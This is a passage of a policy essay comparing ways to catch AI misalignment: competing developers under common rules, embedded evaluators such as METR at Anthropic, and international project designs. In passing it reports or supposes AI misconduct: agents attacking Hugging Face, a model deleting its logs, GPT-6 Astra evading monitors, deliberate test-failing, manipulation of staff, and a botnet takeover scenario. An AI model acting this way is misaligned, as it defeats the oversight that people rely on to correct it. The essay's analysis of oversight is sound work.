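Adding a rival as a check can also speed up the race. Elon Musk backed the creation of OpenAI to offset Google's dominance of AI. In July 2026 he said that OpenAI's creation and Anthropic's later split from it had unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Amodei acknowledges a similar tension in his own strategy, since a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field by staying ahead.

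Supporters of rivalry can reply that a single project would also want to hide its faults, and would find it easier without competitors who might discover them. Companies can also copy each other's good practices as well as their shortcuts. Anthropic's new policy commits it to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It also requires a public report on risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the policy at first but came to view it more positively, partly because of these reports.

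The reply about secrecy is convincing for faults in products on sale, but weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because competitors can't examine them. Forethought notes that developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and expects that they will never release the most powerful capabilities publicly. Anthropic's reports cover some internal models, but the company writes the reports and decides what to redact.

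Copying is also less balanced than the reply suggests. A company can drop a promise in a day at no cost, while adding a safeguard takes money and time. Amodei doesn't rely on the race to the top alone. In the same essay, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies may go.

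## The case for rivals under common rules and outside inspectors

Dario Amodei has long argued that competition can make AI companies more careful, but since September 2026 he has also wanted them to slow down together and let outsiders watch them work. This is a middle position between a single project and free competition. Several developers would keep training frontier models, so experts with different methods and employers could still contradict each other. Common rules would limit how fast the developers could move, and inspectors would work inside each company.

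In the earlier example, a model deletes a log file in 3 of 1,000 practice tasks. An inspector working at the company could see the same records as the engineers and ask them to repeat the experiment. If the managers insisted that it was only a bug, she could tell someone outside. The company could also spend two months investigating without falling too far behind, because its competitors would have to meet the same conditions before training anything much more capable. All this depends on rules that mostly don't exist yet and on an inspector the company can't remove.

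### Amodei's three steps

Employees called for pacing before their chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among the forerunners of OpenAI's own proposal. The letter binds nobody, so its main value is in helping employees disclose problems. People like its signatories will usually be the first to notice a fault, and an engineer may find it easier to raise a doubt after hundreds of colleagues have signed a letter expressing a similar one.

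In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

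Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of a single project make much the same argument for extra time, but Amodei wants several companies to have it at once.

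The first of Amodei's three steps is for every frontier company to admit a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Access to training matters because the records show what behaviour the company rewarded, which tests of the finished model may not reveal. This step would help outsiders notice and confirm a fault, and disclose it if they are free to publish, but it wouldn't give them power to stop the work. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step unilaterally and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

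In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would help a company act on a warning, since it could pause without falling behind its competitors. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. This would also help companies act on warnings, and perhaps help with disclosure. In November Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents to each other, though he also wants to keep export controls in place.

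### Five principles for a law

Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November. Its five principles would help at different points:

- Risk assessment requirements would oblige a company to look for dangers, which should help it notice them.
- Testing and auditing would help to confirm what the company had found, or show that it had missed something.
- Embedded evaluators would help with noticing, confirming and disclosing, as in the September plan.
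- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no humans in the loop. The limits would keep people in a position to notice a fault and give them time to act on it.
- Pacing would slow progress at the frontier more generally, and so make it cheaper for a company to act on a weak warning.

The outline follows Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay compares political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous AI. That power would most clearly help with the final step, acting. But if governments are as slow as Amodei suggests, they may not use it in time, and companies would have to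 slow down enough for officials to keep up.

There is no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Dario Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's outline, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that frontier developers adopt common limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

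OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A tester gives the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p). If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely options.

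Perplexity is easy to measure, and it doesn't depend on a test that a model could recognise and fail in the usual way, by deliberately giving wrong answers. But it doesn't show what a model is trying to do. Two models with the same score could behave very differently after fine-tuning. One might delete logs, for example. Developers could use the score to decide when to look harder, but they would still need another way to find the fault.

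Altman and Brockman's idea for the first threshold is more useful for this. Constantin reports that they think it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If a developer had to stop when monitoring failed, it would have a strong reason to keep its models easy to check. GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade monitors under adversarial conditions suggests that developers may already be close to such a threshold, depending on exactly where it is set.

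Nobody has set the first limit yet. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where it should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen if they didn't. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a promise to prove safeguards before each advance would be a real limit if somebody enforced it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", which is a good argument for making everyone follow the same rule. For now, the proposal would help with acting only if every developer chose to cooperate.

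### What already binds whom

Some weaker commitments and laws exist. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The standards include protections against AI systems gaining unintended access, and President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, though the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

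Three states have gone further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main duties | Step it serves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Confirm |
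| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | Disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Disclose |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Confirm |

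A duty to report incidents helps only after somebody has noticed one and decided that it counts. Three deleted log files in a practice exercise probably wouldn't count. California's whistleblower protections may therefore be more useful than its reporting deadline, because they could help an engineer who disagrees with her managers about what the deletions mean.

The rules are also weak on penalties and timing, and none of the duties in the table would stop a training run. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The first audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The Accord works faster, but according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January, a month after the companies have to hire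 their auditors.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on what outside inspectors can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. Three weeks later METR published a study of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. The study tests whether outsiders can confirm something important inside a company and tell the public about it, though it didn't look for misalignment.

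METR's access was good but incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

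METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

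According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If this is roughly right, safety researchers have about half as long to study each level of capability before the next arrives, unless AI also speeds up their work.

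The inspectors also corrected the company, whose public risk report understated how much AI had sped up its research. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable but hadn't yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the total might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold already.

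METR (2026) had seen similar problems when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to the review. These corrections are fairly small, but a reader with only Anthropic's published reports could not have made all of them.

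Readers have to take much of METR's own assessment on trust too. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing material, Anthropic refused to supply it. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others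 to verify.

This is a real drawback of keeping rivals, since Anthropic hid the evidence because competitors might use it. A worldwide project with no competitors wouldn't have that reason, though a national project would probably have military secrets instead. One remedy would be to let a government body see the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality, so that at least one other group could check the evaluators' reasoning.

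Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion on that point. The reason may have been harmless, but the check would have been one of the more direct ways to find out whether the company was neglecting safety to keep up with rivals.

METR did fairly well at confirming problems and managed some disclosure, but any decision to act remained with Anthropic. Outsiders can also help notice problems. At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors internal agents for misalignment, and found several new weaknesses.

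### Would strict rules amount to centralisation?

Suppose a federal agency had to approve every large training run, every company used the same score to measure progress, and the same evaluators worked in every office. A critic might ask how much competition was left. If the agency wrongly judged a training method safe, every company could use it. Officials could also favour one company until it had no serious rivals, and smaller developers might give up because they couldn't afford the paperwork.

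This still wouldn't be centralisation by Hadshar and Davidson's definition. The rules would centralise the decision to stop, but several groups of experts would remain free to notice and confirm faults. If the agency accepted a company's claim that the log deletions were a bug, engineers at other companies could still test the claim on their own models. They couldn't do that if the government had merged the companies.

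The critic has a better point about the evaluators, because a fault that one evaluator's methods miss could escape notice at every company it inspects. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator with access to all five could also notice that three of them had seen the same odd deletions, which is one of the advantages people claim for a merger. Rules could make missed faults less likely by requiring each company to admit at least two evaluators who work in different ways. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

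Some strict rules might even preserve competition. For example, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would help rivals stay close enough behind the leader to understand its models. Centralisation seems most dangerous when one body decides both which training runs may proceed and who may examine the results, so it would be wise to separate those powers.

### Should companies set their own pace?

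Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the companies should design the solution. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposals, all of which, in Karpf's view, would benefit Anthropic. The company could also revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

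Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid similar salaries by people with a stake in Anthropic would hardly be independent, while evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

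SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

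The November assessment offers evidence for both sides. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. These are the pressures Karpf described in September. METR still criticised the redactions and publicly disputed the company's account of its own speed. A finding that should delay Anthropic's most profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

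Amodei can fairly reply that he isn't asking the public to rely on Anthropic's goodwill, since he wants a law that applies to every frontier company. Such a law could fund evaluators through a levy on the whole industry, bar companies from dismissing them, and give a regulator access to information the public can't see. That would address most of Karpf's worries about independence, but it wouldn't settle who writes the law. Karpf also notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could already do much more to enforce existing rules and hold companies liable for harm. His objection is a good reason to keep companies from choosing their own inspectors, but not to give up on outside inspection.

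### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Amodei admits that some coordination that would help with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. If two companies agreed to hold back better models for six months, their customers would lose the benefit of competition, and a court might well find the agreement illegal.

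A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that arguments that competition harms a particular industry should go to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

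A company can still pause on its own, and each company can separately invite evaluators in. Warning competitors about a dangerous behaviour would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing with them on release dates, although lawyers would want to see what else the companies exchanged. A limit set by Congress would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI's suggestion that developers agree on shared limits carries more legal risk, and White House encouragement probably wouldn't protect them without legislation.

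Supporters of a single project would face the same obstacle and would also need the government to authorise their plan, since a merger of all the leading AI companies would be an extreme case of what antitrust law exists to prevent. Until Congress acts, the companies can do more to help outsiders notice and confirm a fault than to make sure everyone stops when somebody finds one.

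## The case for one international project with several teams inside it

A single project could stop with one order, but there might be nobody left to point out that it should. Some people hope to solve this by authorising one project and including teams and governments that can challenge its conclusions. If a model deleted log files in 3 of 1,000 practice tasks, a second team inside the project could repeat the experiment, and a sceptical member government could block the model's release. The project would have time to settle the disagreement because no competitor would overtake it.

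Nobody has tried this with AI, but four designs are specific enough to examine. Will MacAskill would divide control among governments, while Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse would divide it among teams and officials inside one government's project. Yoshua Bengio would divide the work among laboratories in different countries, and Tom Davidson would divide it between the project and the companies that adapt its models.

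### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly mainly so that the developer has time to slow down. His note for Forethought also proposes who would control the project. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that accept the project's limits on training, and other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

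Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States, with most of the votes, could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These would include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and which basic alignment targets to set, meaning the principles developers train the model to follow. Forethought explains that the plan gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions so that the United States might accept it and the project could avoid excessive bureaucracy.

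The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. MacAskill leaves the number open, but it matters a lot for catching misalignment. Two contractors with different methods could test each other's models, but with a single contractor, all nine governments would probably depend on that company's account of its own work.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding country part of the key.

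### Who could block a doubtful model?

Suppose the contractor's tests look good apart from the unexplained log deletions. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand want to deploy the model, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea want three more months of tests. Deployment needs six of the nine founders to agree, and only five do. The other four can therefore block it, even though together they would have just 7.5% of the votes if the eight smaller founders held equal shares.

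The doubters would have much less power under the draft treaty that MacAskill attaches to his note, which requires two thirds of the votes but leaves out the separate rule about founders. The United States and its four allies would have 59.5% of the votes and would need only 7.2 more percentage points from countries outside the founding group. The doubters would need almost 26 more points to block the deployment. Even if all eight smaller founders opposed the United States, their combined 15% would be less than half the share needed to block it.

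How the project counts nonvoting shares also matters. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could deploy a model alone. MacAskill probably doesn't intend this, since he gives the American share of the votes as 52%, and he says he is almost certainly wrong about some specifics. Still, anyone who uses his plan should keep the rule about founders, because the smaller countries have little protection without it.

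The encrypted weights would give the doubters a similar veto. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, Forethought's posting of the same note, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number s, choose a random polynomial f of degree five with f(0) = s, and give each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal s, while five reveal nothing if the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked by withholding their points. But the project needs unencrypted weights to train or test a model, and somebody could copy them then.

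None of this would stop the training, because starting or pausing a training run isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions. The United States could tell the contractor to carry on while the other members argued about release. This gap is serious because a model can do harm before it is deployed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a vote on deployment might have come too late. The members could partly close the gap through the project's responsible scaling policy, which would need a two-thirds vote. The policy could, for example, require a halt whenever a model tampers with its logs.

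Otherwise the doubters would have to use the kill switches. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept them, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. If the eight smaller founders owned half the chips in equal shares, the four doubters could destroy a quarter of the total, and training could continue on the rest. It is hard to imagine a government destroying billions of dollars' worth of chips because three log files were deleted, though it might do so if the United States seized the project.

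### Checks on people and checks on models

MacAskill says the kill switches and divided weights are meant to keep the United States from taking full control. They mainly stop a government or an executive from misusing an AI that works as its developers intended. Guarding against misaligned AI also requires finding or containing a model that is doing something nobody intended. A kill switch can help with both, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

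A government can't seize a data centre unnoticed, but a misaligned model may pass every test. If all nine governments read the same reassuring report from the same contractor, they may vote unanimously to deploy the model. The voting rules increase the number of people who can vote against deployment, but not the number who examine the model. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for extensive testing, but it doesn't give the founders their own scientists or a right to see the contractor's raw records. His plan is therefore strongest at the action step and weak at the three steps before it.

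Distrust between governments might still help inspectors notice misalignment. Germany would have good reason to search the model for a hidden loyalty to the United States, and its experts might find an accidental fault along the way. Giving at least two founding governments their own inspection teams would improve the plan at little expense.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, and that improvements in software alone won't set off such a dramatic acceleration. Both would make a monopoly less necessary.

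### What happened at Intelsat

MacAskill took his model from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and thought cooperation would impress developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, an American company created by Congress, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

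The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed another 12.5% from other members, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. If the members couldn't agree within 60 days on some matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The satellites reached every continent by 1969, in time for the moon landing. Under new agreements in 1973, the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes, and COMSAT gradually lost its role as manager.

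Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology and later give up some of that control. It is much weaker evidence about catching misalignment, because engineers could usually see when a satellite had failed and didn't have to worry that it was behaving well only until launch. The 60-day rule would also be a poor fit for AI, because members who doubted a model might need longer to confirm a weak warning.

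### Hastings-Woodhouse's checks inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her seven safety features for a US government project, and most of them are checks on models. They comprise channels for reporting and dissent, rules for pausing, a board, separate teams for audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, research on verifying treaties, and limits on automated research. An engineer who saw the log deletions could use several of them in turn:

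1. She could ask a designated colleague to halt the training run at once. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and whoever held it would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.
2. She would explain her reasons to the audit and risk-monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say.
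3. If her managers insisted that it was a bug, she could take the dispute to a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside her chain of command. If she disagreed with their decision, she could appeal.
4. Before the model went any further, its developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next stage was safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

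The board would vote before pre-training, after pre-training, before the project used the model internally, and before anyone gave the model access to more systems or data. These votes are much better than MacAskill's single vote on deployment because they cover the period when the model is running but not yet public.

Many government dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear a complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve complaints, like the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. That would make it harder for managers to acknowledge an engineer's complaint without acting on it. She acknowledges that agencies have sometimes retaliated against people who used such channels, even where their rules forbid it. Nuclear weapons laboratories and space agencies have also relied on internal dissent, with mixed results.

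The audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the project's alignment methods could fail. The risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint but would have no say in which risks to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this separation because people who badly want to proceed may persuade themselves that the danger is small. She goes further than a 1983 National Research Council report on chemical hazards, which distinguished the two jobs but warned that separate staffs might stop talking to each other.

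Civilians with technical expertise would lead the board, and Congress would give it legal power to refuse. By contrast, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, can only make recommendations. Members of the AI board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit some of them from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, because the project may already employ most of the companies' experts. This might work well for the first few years, but later the board might have to rely on former employees of the project it oversees.

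On paper, Hastings-Woodhouse's design protects all four steps. It would also make the project stop often, because she thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them. A government that had set up the project to beat China would find this hard to accept. All of these bodies would also belong to the same government, and she leaves the danger of concentrated power outside her scope. An international project could partly fix this by letting different founders appoint the board's members. That would combine her checks on models with MacAskill's checks on people, and would probably be the best version of a single project.

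### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would separate the teams much further. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards, and might pool their computing power. The laboratories would aim to build safe AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to.

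Bengio's proposal only loosely fits the idea of a single project, because each laboratory could develop its own models. He also doesn't ask governments to close the AI companies. But the laboratories would share their results and wouldn't compete for customers. He hopes they would feel just enough rivalry to work hard while still building on each other's progress.

The network would be good at noticing and confirming faults. A scientist in Montreal who was worried about log deletions could send her experiment to a laboratory in Berlin, whose staff could repeat it on a model they had trained themselves. Her managers would have no authority over the Berlin staff. Under Bengio's plan, if everyone missed the fault and one laboratory created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of comparable ability to defend against it.

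The sharing that makes that defence possible might also cause it to fail. If the Berlin laboratory had adopted the training method that caused the fault in Montreal, its AI might have the same fault. The network's laboratories would need to share evidence freely while keeping some of their training methods different from one another, and Bengio doesn't explain how they would do both.

Outsiders would also learn very little. In comments for the US National AI Advisory Committee in August 2023, Bengio wrote that the laboratories would do classified research and share it only within the network. He worries that a criminal or a rogue AI could study published defences and find ways around them. He expects the network to share some safety methods with all countries, but that wouldn't let an outside scientist check a claim about a particular model.

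Bengio repeated the idea of a network in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024). He wanted its governance to stop people from abusing a superintelligence they could control, and to prevent safety compromises that might produce one they couldn't. He is unusual among supporters of international projects in giving both kinds of check similar weight.

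A year later he co-wrote a more centralised plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It proposed that middle-sized economies share a few core facilities and pool their pre-training, while companies in the member countries do the later training and build products. It called for many small exploratory efforts and a few large but diverse ones, which would preserve some difference in methods. But its argument was mostly about sovereignty and economic strength. It gave more weight to the risk that the United States might cut off access to American models than to the risk that the project's own models might be misaligned.

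Bengio's latest proposals put more weight on regulation. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, called for licences, mandatory incident reports and scientists who are truly independent of the companies. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. He didn't mention the network of laboratories, and regulators could apply these rules to rival companies just as well as to a single project.

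A small piece of the network may already exist. The previous week, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit laboratory Bengio founded, announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. According to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the laboratory aims to build advanced AI that is trustworthy and safe. This is a lot of money for safety research, but Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run would cost about 1.1 billion US dollars in 2026. On its budget, LawZero can't match the largest companies or train a similar model of its own to confirm a fault.

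### Davidson's narrow project

Davidson's project would only pre-train models and test their safety, leaving more than five companies to adapt and sell them. It couldn't sell products, charge monopoly prices or use its AI to influence politics, though Davidson says more work is needed to see whether these limits would hold.

The limits are mostly checks on people, but the arrangement would also make faults easier to notice. Engineers at the different companies could compare what they had noticed and tell the public, unless their contracts forbade it. They would find it harder to confirm the cause of a fault, because none of them would have the pre-training records or be able to repeat the training.

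A worrying exception is the AI agents that the project would build to do its own AI research. These may be the most dangerous models of all, since a misaligned research agent could pass its aims on to the models it helps to train. The companies would have the most freedom to complain, but they wouldn't see how these agents behaved inside the project.

### Who would know, who could tell and who could stop it

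The designs differ most in who controls the evidence:

| Design | Who sees the raw evidence | Who can publish | Who can stop training | Steps it protects best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | The contractor and project staff; other governments have no explicit right to it | Not settled, and strict secrecy is likely | The United States by simple majority; any founder, if it has a kill switch | Act |
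| Hastings-Woodhouse | Technical teams, auditors, risk monitors and the board | Possibly government inspectors, without secret material | Any technical employee briefly; the board or the president for longer | All four, within one government |
| Bengio | Each laboratory's staff, and other laboratories when they share results | Scientists may share results within the network, but rarely outside it | Each laboratory, for its own models | Notice and confirm |
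| Davidson | Project staff; companies see only the finished model | Companies, if their contracts allow it | The project | Notice |

Secrecy weakens all of these designs. An engineer could often report a fault to someone else inside the arrangement, but no design gives her a clear right to show the evidence to an independent scientist. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, proposing a stronger whistleblower law that would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. At present a contractor has to point to a "substantial and specific danger", which would be difficult if the evidence were three deleted log files. The public might still hear very little, since officials could withhold anything they considered a threat to national security.

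### Could the project ignore its own checks?

A project that succeeds in building AGI may no longer need anyone's permission to act. One note in Forethought's series considers whether the first organisation to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the data centres would be in the United States, where American soldiers could seize them. If that happened, the other founders would have only a treaty and 15% of the votes to rely on.

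MacAskill's main answer is to install the physical checks early, while the United States still needs its partners. He expects each member of a coalition to insist on them, because each would fear losing power to the others. Founding countries that supply the chip industry would also have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. This threat would be strong while the project was growing but much weaker afterwards, because its existing chips would keep working.

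He would also make the treaty temporary, with a permanent arrangement to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. A temporary treaty worked well at Intelsat, where the United States lost influence in the second round of negotiations, as it had expected to. But satellites didn't give the United States the means to overpower its partners, and it still needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. With AGI, the second round might come when the United States needed its partners least.

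Bengio's better answer to a seizure of power is to make sure that several countries have comparable AI from the beginning. If one government took over its laboratory, the others could resist. But more organisations could then make a dangerous mistake, and more places would hold weights that somebody could steal.

To catch misalignment, the checks only have to last until somebody finds the fault, preferably in a model that people can still switch off. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would hold its first vote before pre-training began, when the project still depended on Congress for money and had no superhuman AI to help it defy anyone. The board would have several chances to stop a weaker model before it had to stop a very powerful one.

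The greater danger is that the project's leaders would ignore the checks without openly defying them. They could accept a weak safety case because they were in a hurry, leave seats on the board empty, or agree that the log deletions were probably a bug. The default when nobody makes a decision therefore matters. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the model couldn't go on to the next stage without a supermajority, so an empty board would stop the work. Under MacAskill's, training would continue until the United States voted to stop it or another founder was alarmed enough to use a kill switch.

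## How much racing weakens the search for misalignment

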